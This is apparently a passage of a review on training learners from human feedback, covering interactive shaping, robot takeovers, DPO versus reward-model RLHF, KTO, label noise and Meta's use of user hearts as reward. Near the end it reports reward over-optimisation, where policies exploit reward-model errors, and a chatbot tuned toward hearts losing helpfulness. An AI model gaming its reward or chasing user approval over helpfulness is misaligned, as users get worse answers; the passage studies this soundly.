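Most studies of live feedback had fewer than ten teachers, often including the designers. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or tasks. In separate tasks, the learner played a simplified *Bowling* game, searched a maze for treasure while seeing only the parts it had explored, and chased an opponent through a maze. Each person gave feedback by moving a mouse pointer over a scale instead of pressing buttons, so the program received a value between −1 and 1 at every step. The program matched each value to what the learner had been doing 2 seconds earlier in *Bowling* or 1 second earlier in the maze tasks.

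GUIDE adds a person's feedback to the environment reward, which is plain reward shaping. While the person teaches, the program also trains a model to give feedback. After 10 minutes, the person stops and the model supplies the feedback for another 10 minutes.

The underlying learner was DDPG, a method for continuous actions that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their values. In *Bowling*, GUIDE did only slightly better than DDPG alone. In the mazes, its success rate was up to 30% higher, and it reached DDPG's level in half the training time. It also beat a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions, by up to 40 percentage points averaged over all 50 teachers. That version received clicks instead of continuous ratings and did not use the environment reward, so the gap can't be attributed to reward shaping alone.

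According to Bahrpeyma, the central theoretical contribution of research on interactive shaping is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. GUIDE treats feedback as an ordinary reward, with a discount factor of 0.99, yet it works. The choice of tasks may explain why, since they give a learner little chance to gain reward from the kind of loops that ruined other reward-shaping experiments. In the mazes, the learner loses 1 point per step and the highest possible feedback is +1, so constant praise only cancels the penalty for walking in circles, while reaching the target earns 10 points. A *Bowling* game lasts ten rolls whatever the learner does.

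Before teaching, everyone took six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better learners than the group as a whole. The two tests of mentally manipulating shapes best predicted overall success, perhaps partly because the tasks depended so much on finding a way through a maze.

### When standards drift

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed feedback from the same 50 people. They found that the same person sometimes gave very different ratings to nearly identical stretches of behaviour at least 100 steps apart. They suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect the learner to head for the goal. Fatigue or lapses of attention could produce the same pattern, and the analysis doesn't separate these causes.

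Drift is a problem for a network that predicts ratings directly. Suppose a teacher rates exploring at 0.6 and standing still at 0.2, then becomes stricter and rates them at 0.1 and −0.3. Exploring is better by 0.4 both times, but its later rating is lower than the earlier one for standing still. Pref-GUIDE therefore compares ratings only within windows of ten, which cover about 5 seconds, so a shift that affects a whole window equally cancels out. Each window yields 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if its ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. Pref-GUIDE then trains a reward model on these comparisons.

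The researchers used this model to continue training after the teacher left, for 15 minutes in *Bowling* and 50 minutes in the mazes. With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on the tests, it beat GUIDE's predicted ratings in all three tasks. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze, because a careless teacher's ratings are still inaccurate when they are compared with each other.

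A second version combines votes from all 50 people's models on each pair and trains a new model on the average vote. It did best in every task, and in both mazes it beat a reward that experts had designed from distances and explored area. But each learner in the mazes drew on about eight hours of feedback, compared with GUIDE's 10 minutes. Ji and Chen also compared voting with a single model trained on everyone's pooled data, which is a fairer comparison because both use the same amount of feedback. Voting still did better in the mazes, but pooling did better in *Bowling*.

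### Taking over from a robot

Many recent systems let a person briefly take control of the robot, because a rating can't show a robot arm how to line up a memory card with its slot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe one such system, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator watches the robot and, when it gets stuck or is heading toward a failure, steers it with a SpaceMouse, a controller for moving objects in three dimensions. During those steps, the robot carries out the operator's actions instead of its own.

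A program can learn from a takeover in two ways. HG-DAgger, an older method, treats the person's action as the right answer and trains the policy to copy it. HIL-SERL records the state, the person's action, the result and the reward as experience, and uses them to update its action values. The reward comes from an image classifier that recognises when the task is complete. The policy therefore need not keep copying a correction that doesn't help complete the task, and it can switch to a faster movement than the person's if it finds one.

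HIL-SERL still gives people's actions extra influence by how it stores them. One store starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other holds what happens during training. Corrections go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its examples from each store. With 3,000 steps in the first store and 30,000 in the second, the program would use a correction 11 times as often as one of the robot's own steps. The takeover itself is decision biasing, but storing the corrections twice gives it a lasting effect.

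Luo and colleagues tested each finished policy 100 times on most tasks. For the tasks below, HG-DAgger trained for the same number of episodes and received a comparable number of corrections:

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
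| Assemble a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Policies trained with HIL-SERL were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt across the tasks, compared with 9.6 for policies trained by imitation. The operators intervened less as training went on, and eventually not at all.

To test whether the corrections mattered, the researchers replaced them with 200 demonstrations. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, so live corrections were essential for some tasks that need continual small adjustments. Success stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a movement so quick that a person can hardly correct it midway.

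It is less clear that using corrections as experience is better than copying them. HG-DAgger doesn't receive the reward and can't practise beyond what people show it, so HIL-SERL's lead comes partly from trial and error. Comparing HIL-SERL with a learner that receives the same reward and corrections but also copies the corrections would settle the question.

The operator's technique also matters. Luo and colleagues recommend making short, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. If a person repeatedly takes over for long stretches and completes the task, the learner overestimates its action values, particularly early in training, and learning can become unstable. An untrained operator who is trying to help could easily do this.

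More recent systems use takeovers at other points. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several, including ConRFT, which combines copying with Q-learning, and RaC, which learns directly from people's corrections how to recover from mistakes. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the network that estimates action values around the actions people choose, and compares this with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five tasks with a real robot arm. Robot designers therefore have to choose whether feedback should change the policy or the value estimates, just as designers who use button presses do.

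### Judging the last step or advising on the next

Steering a robot requires equipment and some skill, but a person can also suggest an action by pressing a key. Bignold and colleagues compared ten people who advised a learner with ten who evaluated it, which gives some idea of whether people find advising or evaluating easier. All were university students with no experience of machine learning, and each taught one mountain-car learner for a single episode. They had half a second to respond at each step, though they could change this limit. Each evaluation added 1 to the reward or subtracted 1 from it, while the learner took whatever action was advised, accelerating left or right.

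The advisers responded on more than twice as many steps as the other group. They also responded on almost twice as large a share of the steps where they could respond, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, the p-value of the weakest result they accept. Both groups said they were happy with how much time they had spent.

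The difference in accuracy is much clearer. Advice was almost twice as accurate as evaluation, so at most slightly more than half of the evaluations were correct. Advise would give labels this unreliable almost no weight.

The most likely reason is that delay affected the two groups differently. In mountain car the best action is usually the same from one step to the next, so advice to accelerate right is probably still correct if it arrives a step late. An untrained learner's actions change almost at random, so a late "wrong" often gets applied to a good action. The advisers' mistakes were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which supports this explanation. Spreading credit over earlier actions, as TAMER does, might recover much of the lost accuracy.

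The researchers also explained the best strategy to everyone before they started, which removed the main difficulty of giving advice: knowing what to do. Advisers could see the learner obey at once, while a change of 1 point in the reward has no immediate visible effect. The advisers did rate their learner as better at following them, so they may have kept going because it responded, not because they preferred giving advice.

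### Waiting for the teacher to speak up

Another way to get more feedback is to ask for it. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), people sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a robot worked around them. One group could open a feedback window at any time and say whether the robot was keeping enough distance. The program prompted the other group for feedback after every third crate.

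Prompted people gave 9.2 responses on average and unprompted people gave 5.2, with no clear difference in reported mental effort. But 93% of the prompted responses were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones, and the unprompted responses were a much better match for people's later ratings of how safe they had felt. People who open the feedback window themselves can do so just after the robot comes too close, while a prompt may arrive when nothing is wrong.

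The prompts always came as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The researchers also excluded four of the 48 participants because they gave no feedback. A system that waits for people to volunteer feedback has to handle those who never do. The experiment didn't train a robot on either set of responses, so it is still unknown whether fewer but better-timed responses produce a safer robot.

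### Simulated teachers and real ones

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often simulate the teacher. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in which real people trained robots and describe ten as pilots with fewer than 25 participants. The larger studies didn't recruit the people who would eventually work with the robots.

Researchers usually simulate human demonstrators by adding random mistakes to a good policy. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), which studies learning from imperfect demonstrations, warns that this may never capture the mistakes real users make. In its cart-pole test, people's demonstrations earned an average reward of 30.3 and simulated ones earned 26.6. Similar averages can still hide systematic errors, such as going wrong every time the pole swings quickly.

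Real teachers sometimes do better than simulated ones, as in Cederborg and colleagues' study, where people's labels produced better Pac-Man players. Designers usually need a simulation to rank methods correctly, and *Q-OIL* (2026) tests whether simulated takeovers do this. Four people supervised six learning methods on two robot tasks, and the researchers then repeated the training with three kinds of simulated supervisor. The first stepped in at random, as often as people had. The second stepped in when the robot's action had a low estimated value, and the third stepped in based on the robot's progress. Only the third is reported to have produced the same ranking of all six methods as the people did.

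There are 720 ways to order six methods, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But the match comes from four people and two tasks, and the researchers were testing their own simulation. The result also covers only when a supervisor steps in, so it isn't evidence that simulated button presses are accurate. Most comparisons of reward shaping and policy shaping rely on those simulated presses.

### What changed along with the feedback

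The experiments with real people show that feedback can help with images, continuous movements and physical robots. They are much less informative about where to put it, because the compared systems usually differ in several ways at once:

| Comparison | What people did | How the program used it | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER and TAMER | Pressed buttons in both | Predicted feedback chose the action in both | Network, pre-training and reuse of feedback |
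| GUIDE and adapted Deep TAMER | Rated continuously or clicked | Added to the reward, or replaced it | Only GUIDE used the environment reward |
| HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger | Took control in both | As experience, or as actions to copy | Only HIL-SERL used a reward |
| Bignold and colleagues' two groups | Judged or advised | Changed the reward, or chose the next action | Only advice had an immediate visible effect |
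| Pref-GUIDE and GUIDE | Rated continuously in both | Trained a model that supplied reward in both | Comparisons or ratings; voting used more people's data |

The last comparison is the cleanest because both methods started from the same recorded sessions, but both put the feedback into the reward. None of the five comparisons tests reward shaping against policy shaping with the same signal, controls and learner.

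Such a test is fair only if people teach both learners live. Feeding the same recorded ratings into both methods would be easier, but those ratings were reactions to one particular learner. A policy-shaping learner would probably have behaved differently within minutes, and its teacher would have praised and criticised different things.

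## How do language models turn human preferences into updates?

With language models, designers can compare two ways of training on the same human choices, a comparison that was missing for games and robots. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the reward route, these choices are used to train a reward model, which then scores new answers for reinforcement learning. In the direct route, they are used to update the policy without a separate reward model.

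The policy here is the language model. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. For many purposes, a whole answer can count as one action. There is usually no environment reward, so a reward model's output takes its place, as TAMER's predictions did.

### Scoring answers and staying close to the start

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the reward route in three stages. The designer first fine-tunes a model on good example answers, which produces the reference policy, π_ref. This model then writes pairs of answers for people to compare. A reward model, often a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts people's choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

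P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so this is the formula Hosseini and colleagues used, with every person's trust set to 1. A lead of 1.39 points means people choose A 80% of the time. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the choice people made.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value of

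average r(x,y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and KL is the divergence between the new policy and the reference. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those people compared. It also stops the policy from giving one high-scoring answer to everything. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers from the current model, scores them and limits how much each update can change the policy.

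### Removing the reward model

The policy that maximises this penalised score has the product form already given for steering a trained policy, with β in place of λ:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, because there are too many possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

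r(x,y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. Z(x) therefore cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β ln[π*(A)/π_ref(A)] − β ln[π*(B)/π_ref(B)] )

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces π* in this formula with the policy being trained, then adjusts that policy until the formula fits people's choices. The loss is again the negative log probability of each choice. DPO needs no separate reward model and samples no new answers during training. Instead, β ln(π/π_ref) acts as an implied reward, which is positive for answers that training has made more likely.

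Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, the policy stores a preference for each, β is 1, and a person prefers A to B. DPO raises the preference for A and lowers the preference for B by the same amount, which is the step size times the probability that the formula currently gives to the opposite choice. At the start that probability is 0.5, because the policy and the reference are identical. With a step size of 1, two updates on this comparison have the following effect:

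| | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 20% | 34% | 42% |
| Probability of B | 40% | 25% | 18% |
| Probability of C | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Predicted chance that a person prefers A to B | 50% | 73% | 82% |

The second update is about half as large as the first because the policy already predicts the choice fairly well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

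With a single comparison, further updates would keep pushing A up and B down. If ten people compare the answers and eight prefer A, training settles where the predicted chance of someone preferring A is 80%. By then, the model's odds of producing A rather than B have moved from 1:2 to 2:1.

### The same product as policy shaping

Using a reward model gives the same result in this example. A reward model that fits the ten choices scores A 1.39 points above B, and e^1.39 is about 4. The best policy under the penalty therefore multiplies the reference odds of 1:2 by 4, which again gives 2:1. Advise also multiplies the odds by 4 for one "right" at C = 0.8. In the terms used for games and robots, DPO is therefore policy shaping that stores the product in the model's weights.

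However, the factors in the product have different meanings in the two methods. In Advise, both are estimates of which action is best. In DPO, π_ref is a starting point that the designer wants to stay near, and β sets how strongly preferences can move the policy away from it. The same 80% preference multiplies the odds by 16 at β = 0.5, and by about a million at β = 0.1, a common setting. Spread over a 200-token answer, a factor of a million raises each token's probability by only about 7%.

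Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. These conditions are that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards, that training finds the exact optimum, and that, when there is a reference policy, the model can represent the best policy. They also point out that a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons it trains on, and that sampling new answers adds no human judgements. By this argument, training a reward model first should never help, yet many experiments have found that it does.

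### Judging an answer and writing one

A reward model has to score only finished answers, while a policy has to choose every token on the way. To choose the first word well, it needs an estimate of how the rest is likely to turn out. Suppose answers have two words and β is 1. After the first word X, the reference model finishes with an excellent answer, worth 2, 10% of the time and otherwise with a worthless one. After Y, it finishes with a fairly good answer, worth 1, half of the time. The value that the policy needs for each first word is the logarithm of the average of e^r over the reference model's endings:

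- for X, ln(0.1 × e² + 0.9) = 0.49
- for Y, ln(0.5 × e + 0.5) = 0.62

The best policy therefore shifts towards Y as the first word, although the best answer starts with X. These values would change with a different reference model, even if people's preferences stayed the same. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mixture of people's preferences and the reference model's tendencies makes the policy harder to learn than the reward. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A few routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall are enough to teach what a good route is, but a policy must specify the best direction in every square.

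Swamy and colleagues tested this idea by training two policies to summarize online posts, both with DPO's update rule. They trained the first directly on people's comparisons. For the second, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons. The second policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries as a new pair. The second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whatever fraction of the comparisons they used. This test isolates the effect of the reward model and the new summaries better than comparisons of PPO with DPO, which also change the update rule.

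The researchers then tried to rule out other explanations for the gap. Both policies started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps. Nearly tripling the number of posts for which the policy wrote new summaries barely helped, so the number of new samples didn't explain it. A separate reward model predicted held-out human choices better than the reward implied by a DPO policy of the same size. Much smaller reward models were about as good at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

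If that is the reason, the advantage should shrink when judging and writing are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, and the advantage fell to about one point. They made judging harder by scoring summaries on how many words matched a reference summary in the right order, which a judge can't do without knowing the reference. The advantage then disappeared. Both results support the explanation, but GPT-4o, not people, judged the summaries in the main comparison and in the two-word test. Under the theory, the advantage should also disappear with unlimited comparisons, but the dataset was too small to show this.

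### When either model is too weak

Shi and colleagues worked out which route does better when a model can't represent what it has to learn. With unlimited data, the results are:

| | Reward model can represent people's preferences | Reward model is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best behaviour | Both routes are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy is too weak | The reward route is at least as good | Either can be better |

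If the reward model is accurate, reinforcement learning can search for the best policy that a weak model is capable of. DPO instead fits the policy's implied rewards to the comparisons, and the policy with the best fit may not write the best answers. A weak reward model harms reinforcement learning, because its errors carry over into everything the policy learns.

Their experiments used a language model with 774 million parameters and treated another model's scores as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, reinforcement learning with the true reward beat a form of DPO that trained on fresh answers. DPO did better when they left the policy at full capacity and restricted the reward model.

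Training a separate reward model tends to work better than DPO when data is limited. People's choices may depend on only a few features of an answer, such as its accuracy and length, so a reward model can be learned from fewer comparisons. The values that a policy has to learn under DPO also depend on the reference model and may involve many more features. Shi and colleagues proved that DPO can need far more comparisons than a reward model for this reason, though their proof covers a specially constructed task with two-token answers. In training runs with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models also did better than DPO's implied rewards as the data became scarcer.

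### PPO against DPO

DPO outperformed PPO in the original experiments. *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on the summarisation task, DPO had a win rate of about 61%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 57% for PPO. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage in these experiments to a weak reward model that used a small network and had little training.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to programming. PPO needed careful tuning, including large batches and a reference policy that slowly followed the one in training. They also identified a weakness in DPO's loss. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and A is preferred to B in the only comparison. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of B is zero, so a policy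 that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimizes it. The reward route's penalty would keep the probability of C at zero.

This example shows that the loss permits such an outcome, but not how often training produces it. In the worked example with three stored preferences, C's probability hardly changed. But a neural network uses the same weights for different answers, so changing the probability of one can affect another that nobody has compared. In a small test with such networks by Xu and colleagues, DPO raised the probability of one uncompared answer from 11% to 23%. PPO samples from the current policy, so it would generate such answers during training, and the penalty would apply to them.

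Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller difference in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on each of five datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO. It was 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of preference dataset mattered much more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and some datasets left the model worse than before preference training. A larger reward model improved results in mathematics but did little elsewhere.

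Later work doesn't recommend one method for every case. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted preference method because it is simple and efficient. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends DPO when the comparisons are good and varied. It recommends PPO, which has four to eight times the training cost of DPO, when the comparisons cover few kinds of answers or when the model has to find better answers than those in the comparisons.

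Reward-based training can also do worse than DPO. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO for training a language model that writes plans for another learner. GRPO is a reward-based method that samples several answers to each prompt and rates each one against the group's average. The learner succeeded 21% of the time with plans from the DPO-trained model and 18% with plans from the GRPO-trained model. The paper suggests that choosing between plans is naturally a pairwise comparison.

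In the game experiments, putting human feedback into the reward usually worked less well than using it to choose actions. Putting it into the reward can work better with language models, partly because a chat answer normally gets a single score when it ends, so the policy can't return to collect the same praise again. There is also no separate task score for the feedback to distort.

### Learning from one answer at a time

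Instead of comparing two answers, a user may mark a single answer as good or bad, which is the same kind of evaluative feedback as a "right" or "wrong" press. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a direct method for such labels. The method's full name, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, refers to the two psychologists' finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to feel losses more strongly.

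KTO starts from the logarithm in DPO's implied reward, R = ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and gives each labelled answer a value:

- λ_D × σ(β(R − z₀)) if the person approved
- λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − R)) if the person disapproved

Training raises the total value, so an approval pushes R up and a disapproval pushes it down. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy, which equals the average of R over the answers the current policy gives. R − z₀ resembles an advantage because it compares an answer with that average. If training makes a whole class of answers more likely without separating the good ones from the rest, z₀ rises too and the total value increases little.

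Sampling enough answers to compute z₀ exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it. It matches each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages R over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of approvals and disapprovals. When there is one approval for every ten disapprovals, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each approval 10 to 15 times the weight of a disapproval.

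In one test, researchers took comparisons from a public dataset, split each into an approval and a disapproval, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with KTO and with DPO. The model scored 53.5% on a set of school math problems after KTO, compared with 40.0% after DPO and 39.0% before preference training. When KTO used only one answer from each pair, the model scored 50.0%. In another test, KTO matched DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the approved answers. These labels all came from comparisons, so the results don't show how well KTO handles the approvals that users of a chat service choose to give.

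KTO may do better partly because surprising labels have less effect on its updates. If the policy has made an approved answer so unlikely that β(R − z₀) is −4, the approval has about 7% of the influence it would have at zero. A DPO comparison that contradicts the policy by the same margin has nearly twice the influence it would have at zero. KTO therefore tends to learn little from mistaken labels, but it also learns little from correct ones that are hard to fit. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when comparisons contain few errors and contradictions.

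### Flipped labels

A comparison can be wrong because someone clicked on the wrong answer or misread it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each label has the same probability ε of being the reverse of the true preference, which makes 1 − ε the counterpart of consistency in Advise. Let L be the DPO loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

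Suppose 20% of the labels are flipped (ε = 0.2) and the policy gives the true preference a probability of 80%. The ordinary loss is then 0.22 for a true label and 1.61 for a flipped one. The corrected loss is −0.24 for a true label and 2.07 for a flipped one. The average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07, which is 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels. The correction cancels the effect of the flipped labels on average, though it can't identify them.

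The divisor shrinks as label noise increases. It is 0.8 at ε = 0.1 but only 0.2 at ε = 0.4, where dividing by it magnifies random variation between labels by a factor of five. The paper's error bound grows by the same factor. Offsetting that growth would take 25 times as many comparisons, because the bound shrinks only with the square root of their number. At ε = 0.5 the divisor is zero and the labels carry no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 0.05 and 0.2.

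The designer has to know the label-flip rate ε, which can't be estimated from choices on a single pair. If 74% of people choose A, the true preference may be 80% with 10% of labels flipped, or 90% with 20% flipped, and these imply different rewards. Pairs in which one answer is plainly better would give a better estimate, because nearly all disagreement on them must be error.

Even the true value of ε may not help much. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) deliberately flipped some labels and measured how often each resulting policy beat one that DPO had trained on clean labels, so a win rate of 50% means the flips did no harm. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30% flipped. Averaged over the flip rates, the win rate was 40.7% for ordinary DPO and 45.3% for the corrected loss with the true ε.

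The paper's own method weights each comparison by how reliable it appears. Its win rate ranged from 53.4% to 55.1% and was highest when the most labels were flipped. A method that only repaired the damage from flipped labels should reach no more than about 50%, so the weights probably also help in another way. Running the method on clean labels would show how much of the gain comes from handling noise.

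These flips were random, but real mistakes are more likely on some pairs than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the probability of a flip vary with the example. Two long answers that differ in one technical detail will probably be mislabeled more often than a polite answer and an insult, so a single ε would correct too little for the first pair and too much for the second.

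### Disagreement that isn't error

Correcting for noise can do harm when people want different things. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, and the designer assumes the minority made mistakes and sets the error rate ε to 0.4. The corrected loss then trains the model as if everyone preferred the short answer.

Sometimes no reward model can represent a group's preferences. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Swamy and colleagues suggest training models that compare two answers directly, without placing every answer on one scale.

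DPO and KTO also treat disagreement differently. If 60% of people prefer A to B and β is 1, DPO's best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by 1.5. If the reference policy gives B twice as often as A, DPO's best policy still gives B more often, with odds of 4:3. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this a failure and show that KTO's update moves the policy towards the majority's answer. They also warn that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that the people in public datasets don't represent the wider population.

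Another approach is to handle groups with different preferences separately. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts GRPO to do this. On an artificial dataset, its main score for overlap with the preferred text rose from 0.608 to 0.627 for one model and from 0.608 to 0.614 for another. These gains are small, and word overlap is a rough measure of whether an answer suits the person asking.

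### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A reward model only approximates people's judgement, and reinforcement learning will exploit its errors. At first, answers with higher scores are also better. Later, scores keep rising while people's opinion of the answers falls, for instance because the policy has learned to write needlessly complicated answers that the reward model overrates. This over-optimisation is the counterpart of a learner that circles to collect praise. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy delays over-optimisation but doesn't correct the reward model. DPO is also vulnerable, since Xu and colleagues proved that any policy PPO reaches by exploiting a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimises DPO's loss.

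Another remedy is to collect new judgements during training and update the reward model with them. These judgements cover the policy's current answers, including those that exploit the old reward model's errors. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this with written criticism in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. In their experiments, a stronger language model took the place of a human expert, writing a critique of each answer and then a score out of 100.

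In one task, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments for research on AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. A copy of the smaller model served as the reward model. Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scored answers. They treated that improvement as 100% and measured how much of it each cheaper method recovered:

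| Reward model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated, with training stopped once the expert's scores fell | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by rewriting its grading instructions | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Fine-tuned repeatedly on new critiques, with fewer samples | About 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned repeatedly on new critiques, with more samples | 100% | 100% |

When the reward model was never updated, over-optimisation began within a few hundred training steps. For the stories, rewriting the grading instructions helped once, but further rewrites added little. For the research plans, rewriting them was no better than not updating the reward model. Fine-tuning worked much better, recovering about 80% of the improvement in the stories with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, and all of it in the research plans with 10 times fewer.

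The written critiques were essential to this result. Ye and Benton also trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as the largest fine-tuning run. Each update restored the reward model's agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against it again within 200 steps. In a separate comparison, critiques worked as well without scores as with them. Unlike a score, a critique gives reasons that may also apply to the next story.

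Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was more available and probably more consistent than a person would be. The smallest fine-tuning run for the stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. A human expert who spent ten minutes per critique would need 500 hours to write the first 3,000.

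## What happens when users' reactions retrain a deployed model?

Expert critiques take hundreds of hours to write, but users of a popular chat service react to its answers constantly, without being paid. Some reactions are explicit judgements, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Others are implicit in what people do anyway, such as copying an answer, rephrasing a question, rewriting the model's code or accepting a suggestion. Explicit reactions are easier to interpret but scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) puts the share of users who give feedback such as thumbs at 1–3%. Its method instead uses mouse movements to train models to write answers that users are more likely to point at.

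### Following a heart into an update

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's whole process, from collecting users' reactions to releasing a model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The researchers chose hearts after checking which reactions were associated with users coming back. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and cheerful users may both leave more hearts and stay longer.

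Each logged example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the model's answer, and a 1 if the user left a heart or a 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples with the share raised to 10%. They also tried to filter the data, because users rarely reward a refusal even when the model is right to refuse. The filter barely helped, so they left those examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

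They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict the probability of a heart. This is a feedback model like TAMER's, except that silence counts as 0. To check it, they averaged its predictions over 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions produced among real users.

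The prediction became one of three rewards for a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Finally, the researchers randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each:

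| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to almost 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many.

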